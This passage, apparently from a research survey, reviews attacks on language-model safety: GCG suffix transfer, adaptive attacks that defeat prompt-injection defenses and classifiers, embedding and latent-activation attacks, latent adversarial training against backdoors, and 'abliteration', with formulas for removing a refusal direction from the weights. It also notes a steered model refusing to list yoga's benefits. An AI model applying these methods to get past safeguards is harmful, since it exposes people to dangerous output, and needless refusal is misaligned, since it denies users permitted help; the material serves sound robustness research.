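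Gradients help a great deal in forcing a model to output random tokens. The best method that didn't use them had a loss of 10.51. However, the comparison removed features that some methods rely on for jailbreaking, such as prompt templates and scores from a judge. This task also differs from getting a harmful answer, because a harmful answer can take many forms and ordinary language can persuade a model to give one.

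*Claudini* ran a more realistic test on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best published method fooled it on 47.5% of 40 harmful queries, while an attack algorithm written by an AI agent fooled it on 80%. The lower figure therefore reflected the limits of the published attacks as well as the weakness of the safeguard.

### Transfer to other models

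An outsider can't compute gradients on a closed model but can find a suffix using open models and try it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on two open model families, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
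| Best short suffix | 47.4% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, a request counts as broken if any of three short suffixes, or a long combination of them, worked. The paper's text gives slightly higher rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than its table does. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted the attack as a success if at least one was harmful. The high rate for GPT-3.5 may be partly due to Vicuna's training data, which included outputs from ChatGPT.

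GCG became famous because these results suggested that anyone with an open model could jailbreak a closed one. Even in the original experiments, though, further optimization didn't always improve transfer. Success on closed models rose during the first half of a run and then fell, although the loss on the open models stayed low. The suffix had apparently begun to fit quirks of the open models.

Later studies found that transfer is inconsistent. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* reported in 2023 that a suffix for Vicuna-7B lost much of its effect on other models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open models. Some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between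 two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over from one to the other. A better predictor was how far the suffix pushed the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal. Transfer between models was also asymmetric. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on the less resistant Qwen 2.5 than suffixes from Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

Suffixes transfer more reliably between models of the same family, which share much of their safety training. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) uses methods other than GCG to search for short suffixes on the smallest model in each of three families. On average, the resulting sets of suffixes worked on 77% of 470 requests that were not used in the search.

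Hofer and colleagues studied how well prompt injection attacks transfer to new tasks and models. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent will follow them. Attacks optimized on small open models transferred well to new tasks on the same model but not to GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. Attacks that a language model wrote directly against GPT-5 did succeed about 5% of the time. Injection is harder than getting a harmful answer because the agent has to carry out a specific action correctly, so the failure to transfer isn't directly comparable with the results from 2023. It still suggests that the early transfer results are a poor guide to newer models.

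A suffix found on one model can still be a useful starting point for attacking another. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) describes DeGCG, which finds a suffix on one model and continues the search on the target. This worked better than using the suffix unchanged, but it requires gradients from the target, so it doesn't help an outsider attack a closed model. Poor transfer gives a company with private weights some protection against outsiders, but it doesn't show that the model would withstand GCG run directly on it, which only someone inside the company can do.

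### Gradients against other searches

Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, who helped develop GCG, later co-wrote the best-known argument against relying on it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they and their colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. They argue that those rates came from testing with fixed lists of old attacks or with weak searches not adapted to the defense.

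They used four kinds of adaptive attack. Gradient attacks followed GCG. In reinforcement learning attacks, a language model proposed prompts, received feedback on how well they worked, and was trained on the results. In search attacks, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising prompts from a growing pool. Human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The table gives the main automated results.

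| Defense | Approach | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
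| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter inputs with a classifier | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs with a classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
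| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 76%; 95% with knowledge of the defense |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the defenses. It does show that their original evaluations had established little. In MetaSecAlign's evaluation, for instance, a fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2%.

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text, because the space of prompts is enormous and discrete, and a small change in wording can alter a model's behavior unpredictably. But they ran GCG against only one of the 12 defenses, RPO, where it came within two percentage points of reinforcement learning. They therefore base their judgment of gradient attacks mostly on experience and earlier work.

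Their other attacks didn't need gradients, but some benefited from grey-box access, meaning information a customer would not see. The reinforcement learning attack against RPO and Circuit Breakers received a score based partly on the probability the model assigned to a harmful target text. The search attack against the classifiers received the classifier's confidence.

People collectively did even better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of the 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, but sometimes hundreds tried, while the search ran once per scenario with no restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search, so a typical participant may not have outperformed it. The comparison did not include a gradient attack.

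Direct comparisons of GCG with other automated attacks give mixed results. Hofer and colleagues compared it with TAP, in which one language model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and revises the rest after seeing the target's responses. On agents built on the small model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%. The researchers attribute GCG's lower rate to unstable optimization at reasonable budgets. TAP used GPT-5 to write its prompts, so the comparison also shows how much a strong language model can contribute to an attack.

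Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, tested GCG and TAP on ordinary harmful requests, along with PAIR, a simpler relative of TAP.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 89.9% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.3% | 56.6% | 69.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7% | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 57.2% | 78.6% |

GCG was the strongest of the three on every model except R2D2, whose developers trained it against attacks they generated during training. A tester who used only GCG would have judged R2D2 the safest of the four models, even though TAP broke it on more than three-quarters of requests. On Llama-3-8B, GCG had a success rate of only 1.9%, while an attack that combined a long template with a suffix search guided by token probabilities reached 91.2%.

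The first premise therefore fails as a general claim about prompt attacks. Gradients clearly help force a model to output particular tokens, and on some models they give the strongest jailbreaks. On others, a search without gradients finds failures that GCG misses almost completely. Since every successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst case, a tester should run several kinds of attack and report the highest success rate.

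Defenders of gradient methods can reply that people and language models tend to write prompts that make sense. GCG isn't limited to such prompts, so it can find strings that nobody would think to try. If the worst case covers all prompts, these strings count as much as a clever role-play. An attacker can also combine them with other methods. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and nearly all then worked. On Claude 2, a suffix that had failed by itself worked after a word game that replaced key terms in the request.

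GCG's suffixes are also easy to detect because they look like gibberish, which has high perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and is calculated as the exponential of the average loss per token. Mura and colleagues built a filter that checks the perplexity of every run of ten tokens, with a threshold set to block only 0.5% of harmless prompts. It reduced GCG's success rate to zero on all 13 models they tested. However, they didn't adapt GCG to avoid the filter, and anyone running the weights themselves could leave the filter out.

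Their own attack, LatentBreak, gets past the filter by keeping the request readable. It replaces words with synonyms, choosing ones that move the model's activations closer to the average for harmless requests. It needs access to the activations but not to gradients. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 28.3% of requests without the filter and 23.9% with it. White-box access can therefore help an attacker find ordinary-looking prompts, even when GCG does poorly.

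### The cost of an attack

Success rates hide large differences in effort. A template costs almost nothing to try, while one step of GCG runs the model hundreds of times. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure this effort in FLOPs. They approximate the cost of running a model once as

FLOPs = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

and add the cost of computing gradients, writing new prompts and judging the answers. They can then plot the share of requests that an attack has broken against the average computation it has used. The study covers ten open models and three attacks: GCG, PAIR and a set of ready-made templates.

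Model size affected GCG much more than it affected templates. The table shows success after ten steps and the computation, in trillions of FLOPs, needed to succeed on half the requests for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | GCG success | GCG computation | Template success | Template computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 173.7 | 98% | 13.4 |
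| 7 billion | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |

The effort needed to break half the requests rose 20-fold for GCG from the smallest model to the largest, but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against gradient attacks and poorly against attacks that take little effort.

Part of the increase for GCG comes from how compute is counted. A GCG step consists mostly of runs of the target model, so attacking a model about 15 times larger takes nearly 15 times as much compute per step, even if the larger model is no harder to break. A template attempt also includes running a judge whose size stays the same, so its total compute grows more slowly. The success rates don't have this problem, and they also fall more for GCG than for templates.

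The study ran GCG for only ten steps with 128 candidates each. That is 1,280 evaluations, and the original setting used 200 times as many. The results show which attack works better when compute is limited, but not what GCG could do to a 7-billion-parameter model in an overnight run, which is closer to what a worst-case test needs to measure.

An attacker can save money by finding a suffix on a cheaper model and using it on another. In the study's transfer test, this worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, and the success rate leveled off after the first few steps. The size of the saving is unclear because the paper identifies the source model as Tulu3-8B-DPO in its setup but as Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is about 16 times smaller, in its results.

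Different attacks sometimes agree on which version of a model is safest. Tulu 3 was published at several stages of training, and all three attacks succeeded least often against the version that had just learned from example answers. Two later rounds of training raised the success rate from 31% to 54% for GCG and from 50% to 90% for templates.

Qwen3-4B's developers also released a version with extra safety training against adversarial prompts in natural language. The training reduced the success rates of attacks that use readable prompts, from 98% to 75% for PAIR and from 86% to 83% for templates, but it raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Whether the training appears to make the model safer therefore depends on which attacks a developer tests with.

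## Attacks on input embeddings and hidden activations

GCG uses most of its computation to check whether token swaps chosen using the gradient lower the loss. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can avoid this work by feeding the first layer vectors that need not match real tokens. Embedding-space attacks optimize these input vectors directly, while latent perturbations change the activations at later layers.

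Attacks on input embeddings and attacks on hidden activations can both make a model produce almost any chosen output. This makes the results hard to interpret, because a tester learns little about a model from an attack that would get the same output from any model.

### Searching over vectors

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, left the model's weights and the request unchanged and placed 1, 5 or 20 free vectors after the request. Their attack improves these vectors by repeating the update

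e(t+1) = e(t) − α · sign(∇L(F(x ‖ e(t)), y))

Here e(t) is the free vectors after t steps, x is the embeddings of the request, and ‖ is concatenation. F is the model, y is the target answer, such as "Sure, here is how to pick a lock", and L is the loss on that target. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with each number in the free vectors. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, and the step size α was 0.001.

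Suppose the gradient for three of the numbers is (0.5, −0.002, 0.03). Ordinary gradient descent would move the first number 250 times as far as the second. The signed update moves all three by 0.001, lowering the first and third and raising the second. Schwinn and colleagues tried four other update rules and found this one the most stable. Details like the choice of update rule later became part of a dispute over how well the Circuit Breakers defense resists embedding attacks.

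An individual attack fits a separate set of vectors to each request, while a universal attack fits one set to many requests by minimizing the average loss over them.

The free vectors give an attacker far more choice than tokens do. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each vector contains 4,096 numbers, so 20 free vectors contain 81,920. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10^24,660 combinations. The attack can also change all the vectors at once.

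### Results on models from 2023

Schwinn and colleagues tested harmful requests on four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each run had 200 steps, and they checked the output after every tenth step, which gave 20 outputs. The table shows their results with 20 free vectors.

| Model | Individual: first compliant output | Individual: any output | Universal: last output | Universal: any output |
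|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.5% | 100% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| LlamaGuard | 95.8% | 100% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Mistral | 98.1% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Vicuna | 93.3% | 97.9% | 71.2% | 97.7% |

The first column gives the success rate for the output from the step at which the model first produced the target opening. The "any output" columns give the cumulative success rate, which counts a request as a success if any output during the run succeeded. This scoring difference explains the rise from 68.5% to 100% on Llama 2. With only one free vector, the two rates were 53.8% and 89.4%.

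Counting every output is reasonable in a worst-case test, since an attacker can keep the best one. But it amplifies scoring mistakes, and Schwinn and colleagues scored outputs with the same kind of refusal-phrase list as the early GCG studies.

Part of the success may also come from the target opening. According to the paper's appendix, the model wrote 100 tokens after receiving the request, the free vectors and the target opening. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that supplying an opening, with no other attack, worked on 27.7% of their test requests to the same version of Llama 2.

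Other measurements suggest that the attacks did more than remove refusal phrases. A separate classifier rated every model's answers except Vicuna's as significantly more toxic under attack. Perplexity did not rise, so the models were not producing gibberish. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the instructions were correct.

The attack also took little compute. Attacks on individual requests got a compliant opening after nine steps on average, and the researchers estimate that comparable text attacks are about 10,000 times slower. A universal attack trained on 130 requests succeeded on 93.6% of the remaining requests after 90 steps, compared with 88.8% for fine-tuning the model for 50 steps to remove its safeguards. The embedding attack needed a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning did. The fine-tuning was brief, so this comparison doesn't show which method would do better with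 more effort.

These models all date from 2023, but later work found similar weaknesses. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack that gets past safety training by making small changes to the embeddings of high-risk words. Che and colleagues ran universal embedding attacks on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 600 forward and 600 backward passes. Their GCG attacks needed at least 5,120 forward passes.

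### Recovering unlearned facts

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Of the 55 short-answer questions the researchers wrote, the original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model answered 3.6%, or two questions. The attack optimized for an agreeable opening that did not contain the answer, so the target text could not have supplied a correct answer.

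The best attack raised the score to 30.9%. It used a universal vector and converted activations in the model's intermediate layers into words to find answers there too. With only the final layer, it reached 25.5%. Individual attacks and attacks with 20 vectors did worse. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that a very flexible attack made the model produce the opening without making it more likely to continue with the right answer.

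Repeated sampling, a much simpler method, did nearly as well. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model, with randomness set high, and at least one answer was correct for 27.8% of questions. Combining sampling with embedding attacks raised this to 38.2%. That is higher than the original model's score, but the original model was scored on only one answer per question.

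These scores overstate what an attacker who didn't know the answers could learn. When asked for the name of the three-headed dog, the attacked model gave several emojis before "Fluffy", and the keyword check counted this as correct. Someone who didn't know the answer would have to pick it out of many wrong ones. On average, 9.7% of outputs contained the right answer when the attack had produced the desired opening, compared with 3.6% for plain sampling.

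### Perturbing inner layers

A latent perturbation adds a vector, usually written δ, to the activations partway through the model, and the remaining layers process the result as usual. The tester has to choose a layer, a set of token positions and a limit on the size of δ, and these choices determine how a successful attack should be interpreted.

A successful attack at an early layer reveals more about the model's computation than one near the output, because the perturbation has to act through most of that computation. A perturbation near the output can determine the next token almost directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, compared several layers and chose layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from attacking several layers at once, and chose layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.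 Che and colleagues used layer 5 of Llama 3.

The choice of positions to perturb matters for a similar reason. An attacker who could alter the activations at every position in the answer could dictate each word as the model wrote it. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt positions, so they could affect the answer only through attention. Che and colleagues perturbed the positions of a fixed instruction that came before every question.

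The usual measure of the size of δ is its L2 norm, or length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The attack must keep this length at or below a limit ε. Projected gradient descent takes a gradient step and then, if δ is too long, shrinks it back to the limit without changing its direction. Suppose ε is 1 and a step moves δ to (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5. Dividing both numbers by 1.5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The next gradient step starts from there.

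Without a limit on how far it can change the activations, an attack could replace those for "How do I pick a lock?" with something unrelated, and the test would no longer be about that request. Schwinn and colleagues set no explicit limit because they wanted to test the worst case, although their attack takes 200 steps of 0.001 and so can't change any number by more than 0.2.

The same perturbation limit ε may be large relative to the activations at layer 4 but small at layer 30, because activations tend to have larger norms in later layers. The components of an activation also vary by different amounts. Casper and colleagues tried a measure of perturbation size that corrected for this variation, but it made no clear difference, and they found perturbation size hard to interpret.

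They also clipped each altered number to the range they saw in unaltered activations. This rules out extreme values but allows unnatural combinations, much as an adult can be two meters tall or weigh 40 kilograms but is hardly ever both. The attack therefore doesn't show whether a prompt could cause the same failure.

Testing attacks at several size limits is more useful than testing at one. If attacks with ε = 10 break two models every time, but attacks with ε = 1 break one on 10% of requests and the other on 60%, only the smaller limit distinguishes them. Random perturbations of the same size are a useful comparison, because if they also break the model, the failure doesn't depend on a careful search. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) finds that safety training can fail under random noise in the activations or weights, and under quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. *Probing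 the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) finds that safety training that improves a model's answers can still leave it vulnerable to small, targeted changes in its hidden activations.

### Whether inner layers make failures easier to reach

Casper and colleagues attack inner layers because they hypothesize that failures are easier to trigger there, where concepts are more abstract. A latent attack could also be stronger simply because it controls more numbers.

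Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, provides evidence for the simpler explanation. Fort tried to make small models, with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, continue a text with an exact sequence of tokens. The longest sequence the attack could control followed the rule

t_max = κ · a

where a is the number of input positions whose activations the attacker controls and κ is a constant for each model. Controlling one position was enough to dictate up to about 100 tokens in some models.

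Fort compared this with swapping input tokens in a model with 70 million parameters. To control one output token, an attacker had to change about eight input tokens or about 1/24 of the activations at a single position. Changing all the activations at one position therefore controlled nearly 200 times as many output tokens as changing one input token. But those activations consisted of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits to specify. The activations held about 500 times as much information, so they gave the attacker no more control per bit than tokens did.

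This explains much of the gap between free vectors and tokens, but it doesn't test the hypothesis about abstract concepts. Fort changed the activations just after the embedding layer, before any further processing. The attacks also aimed to produce exact text rather than to get past a refusal. A direct test would attack several layers of the same model, with the same number of free dimensions and comparable limits on the size of the changes, and measure how often the model gave harmful answers.

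Training experiments provide indirect evidence of whether attacks on inner layers expose failures that attacks on the embedding layer miss. If they do, training a model to withstand inner-layer attacks should protect it better. Casper and colleagues compared the two kinds of training and got mixed results. For a classifier of violent text, inner-layer training improved the trade-off between ordinary and adversarial performance by only about 1% more than embedding training. When they tried to remove backdoors from Llama 2, inner-layer training did better with one dataset and embedding training with another.

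### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while an attack is changing its activations. Casper and colleagues write the goal as

minimize over θ: the sum over examples of max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with the length of δ at most ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f for the layers before the attack and g for the layers after it. The inner step searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on the desired answer y. The outer step then changes the weights to lower that loss.

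In this version, the attack pushes the model away from a good answer without aiming for any particular bad one. Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack targeted, so that it looks for a perturbation that makes a specific harmful answer likely. For a harmful request, training goes as follows:

1. The model processes the request, and the attack starts with a small perturbation at each chosen layer.
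2. With the weights frozen, projected gradient descent adjusts the perturbations to make the harmful answer more likely.
3. With the perturbations in place, a training step changes the weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. Additional training on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful.

The attack restarts with each batch of requests, so the model has to resist new perturbations as its weights change. Some targeted training runs used a model that had also been trained against embedding attacks. The table compares such a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the original and with a version that had only additional refusal training.

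| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Refusal, embedding and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplied opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The last version resisted every prompt attack at least as well as the others, even though its adversarial training used only attacks on vectors. The table has no Llama 3 model trained only against embedding attacks, so it's unclear how much of this robustness came from attacking inner layers. Sheshadri and colleagues did include that comparison for Llama 2, and adding inner-layer attacks gave the best average robustness. This supports the idea that attacking inner layers exposes additional failures, at least for this model and these attacks.

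The protection modestly lowered Llama 3's score on a general-knowledge test, from 63.9% with refusal training alone to 61.3%, and training took nine times as many passes through the model. R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes, needed more than 700 times as many passes as latent training did on Llama 2. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) also describes training against attacks on activations as much more efficient than training against adversarial prompts, but notes that adversarial training can make models less useful.

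Sheshadri and colleagues found larger gains for backdoors. They took five models in which other researchers had hidden a trigger that caused harmful answers, and trained them without using the trigger. They scored the answers with a reward model, which gives safer text higher scores. For one backdoor, the average score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after the same training with latent attacks. However, in some of Casper and colleagues' runs, training with latent attacks but without the trigger made a backdoor stronger.

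Models with latent training can still be broken. Sheshadri and colleagues manually got a dangerous answer from their Llama 3 model by presenting the request as a question about history. They also used latent training to strengthen the unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then tried to reverse the unlearning by repeatedly fine-tuning the models on two examples. Within 20 steps, models regained on average 74.7% of their lost performance without latent training and 59.9% with it.

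Che and colleagues found a similar weakness. They combined latent training with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts the residual stream. The model scored 32% on questions about hazardous biology, against 25% for guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score to 39%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 64%, close to the original model's 70%. Plain RMU did somewhat better in this study, with corresponding scores of 26%, 34% and 57%. Latent training prepares a model for limited changes to its activations, but an attacker who fine-tunes the weights can exceed those limits.

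### Knowledge, refusal and forced answers

When an attack makes a model state a fact it is not supposed to provide, there are three possible explanations. The attack may have recovered knowledge that unlearning had only hidden, or suppressed a refusal to share knowledge the model could readily use. It may also have forced the answer, meaning that the optimization encoded the answer in the embeddings or activations and the model only turned it back into text.

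Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, show how easily forcing can happen. They used TOFU, a set of questions about writers its creators invented, so an ordinary model couldn't have learned about them. They optimized free vectors to produce the full correct answers in models that had never seen the facts, models trained on them, and models trained on them that had then unlearned them by one of seven methods. The table gives the average number of free vectors needed.

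| Model's history | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The attack produced the answers about as easily from a model that had never seen them as from one that had. Results varied a lot between questions, so a small difference could have gone undetected. Still, a tester clearly couldn't use this attack to tell whether unlearning had worked. Chen and colleagues also made models output random characters, which no model could have memorized. One free vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

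Newer studies measure how much text a single vector can make a model produce. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that one vector could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary text, or make a model produce nearly 800 random tokens. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, required every token to be correct when the model generated the text by itself. They still reached an average of 1,438 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B and 214 on a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Restricting the search to fewer dimensions raised these averages to 1,697 and 697.

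A forcing vector can badly damage the model's other abilities. When Tarasov and colleagues added one to an ordinary task, performance fell moderately on multiple-choice tests and collapsed almost completely on tests that required written answers. This happened even when the original text was also in the prompt. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored the model's abilities. A tester who suspects forcing can therefore check whether the model can still answer unrelated questions under the same attack.

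Universal attacks are a stronger check. Che and colleagues optimized every attack to work on any question so that they could distinguish eliciting a capability from forcing an answer. A fixed vector can't contain the right answer to a question that wasn't used to optimize it, so if it improves the model's answers to new questions, the extra information probably came from the model.

The new questions are essential because a universal vector could still memorize the answers to the ones used to create it. Che and colleagues optimized their attacks on 64 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so the correct answers contain only 128 bits of information. Tarasov and colleagues estimate that a single vector supplied an average of 4,391 bits about the text it reproduced on Llama-3.1-8B. A high score on the original 64 questions could therefore reflect memorization alone.

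Even testing on new questions doesn't rule out every shortcut. If the correct option were usually the longest, a vector could make the model choose long options without recovering any biology. Running the same attack on a model that never learned the subject would reveal this, since its score would rise too. To tell whether the attack recovered hidden knowledge or only suppressed a refusal, evaluators need another comparison, such as a multiple-choice test scored by the options' probabilities. If the model favors the correct option without an attack, it can use the knowledge and was only refusing to share it.

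| Explanation | Does the attack work on new questions? | Does it work on a model that never learned the facts? | Does the model favor the right option without an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge recovered | Yes | No | No |
| Refusal suppressed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer forced | No | Yes, on the original questions | Not necessarily |

By these standards, the Harry Potter results are good evidence that unlearning left knowledge behind. The optimization target never contained the answers, and a universal vector trained on a quarter of the questions elicited correct answers to 28.6% of the others. Chen and colleagues' objection applies to attacks whose target is the fact itself. Their TOFU results do show a weakness in Schwinn and colleagues' TOFU experiment, which included no model that had never seen the invented writers. In that experiment, embedding attacks made the unlearned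 models' answers share more words with the correct ones. The target was only "Sure, the answer is", which rules out the most direct kind of forcing, but some of the extra overlap could have come from answers that were fluent, on topic and wrong.

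## Removing the refusal direction

An attack that optimizes activations toward a target answer can itself put that answer into the model, so a tester has to rule this out. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe an attack that has no target answer. For each model, they calculated one vector, the refusal direction, and removed it from the model's activations. Most of the models then stopped refusing most harmful requests.

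### Finding the direction

The method starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The researchers run the model on each one and record its activations at the tokens just after the request, where the model is about to begin its answer. At a given layer and token position, they average the activations for each set and subtract:

r = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

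Suppose a toy model's activations are vectors of three numbers, averaging (4, 5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Averaging cancels much of what varies within each set, such as the length of the request, and leaves what differs consistently between the sets. That difference could be refusal or a concept such as danger. Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does.

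Each combination of layer and token position gives a different vector, so a model with 32 layers and five suitable positions has 160 candidates. The researchers tested them on 32 more requests of each kind and picked the vector whose removal most reduced the probability of typical refusal openings such as "I cannot". To qualify, a vector also had to cause refusals of harmless requests when added, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might work merely by blocking the word "I".

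### Removal and addition

To remove the direction from an activation x, the attack subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

x' = x − r(r · x), where r has length 1

For x = (2, 1, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product r · x is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5), which has no component along r because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Arditi and colleagues repeat this subtraction at every layer and token position so that no later layer can restore the component.

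Researchers can also test whether adding the direction causes refusal. Adding the full difference, (3, 4, 0), to a typical harmless activation of (1, 1, 1) produces (4, 5, 1), the average for harmful requests. If the direction controls refusal, the model should now refuse a harmless request.

An attacker could also suppress refusal by subtracting the full difference at the layer it came from, at every token position, but this disturbs the activations for harmless requests more than removal does. Subtraction would turn (1, 1, 1) into (−2, −3, 1), which is far from both averages, while removal would turn it into (0.16, −0.12, 1). On text that Llama-3 8B had generated, removal raised the model's average loss from 0.195 to 0.213, and subtraction raised it to 0.441.

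### Making the change permanent

Removing the direction while the model runs requires software that intervenes at every layer. Editing the weights once has the same effect. Each layer multiplies some internal vector t by a weight matrix W and adds the result, Wt, to the residual stream. The edit replaces W with

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

which removes the component along r from every column of W. The layer can then no longer write anything in that direction.

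Suppose the stream is (0.8, −0.6, 5), which has no component along r, and a layer would normally add (1, 0.5, 2). Removing the direction after the addition turns (1.8, −0.1, 7) into (1.2, −0.9, 7). The edited layer instead adds (0.4, −0.3, 2), which also gives (1.2, −0.9, 7). The stream starts with the token embeddings, so the attacker has to edit the embedding table as well as every later matrix that writes to the stream.

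The procedure requires only running the model, averaging and subtracting, so it needs no gradients. It uses harmful requests but not harmful answers, which Arditi and colleagues had to collect when they fine-tuned a model for comparison. They estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computation. The edit is now known as "abliteration", and Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that automated tools and many edited models are publicly available.

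### Results on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. On Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

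The edited models kept most of their other abilities. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics fell by less than one percentage point on average, although Qwen 7B's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which a model without safeguards might well answer differently.

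The researchers also used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to compare removal with other attacks. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's request. Someone running the weights can leave this prompt out, so the researchers tested removal with and without it.

| Model | Removal, with system prompt | Removal, without system prompt | GCG, with system prompt |
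|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
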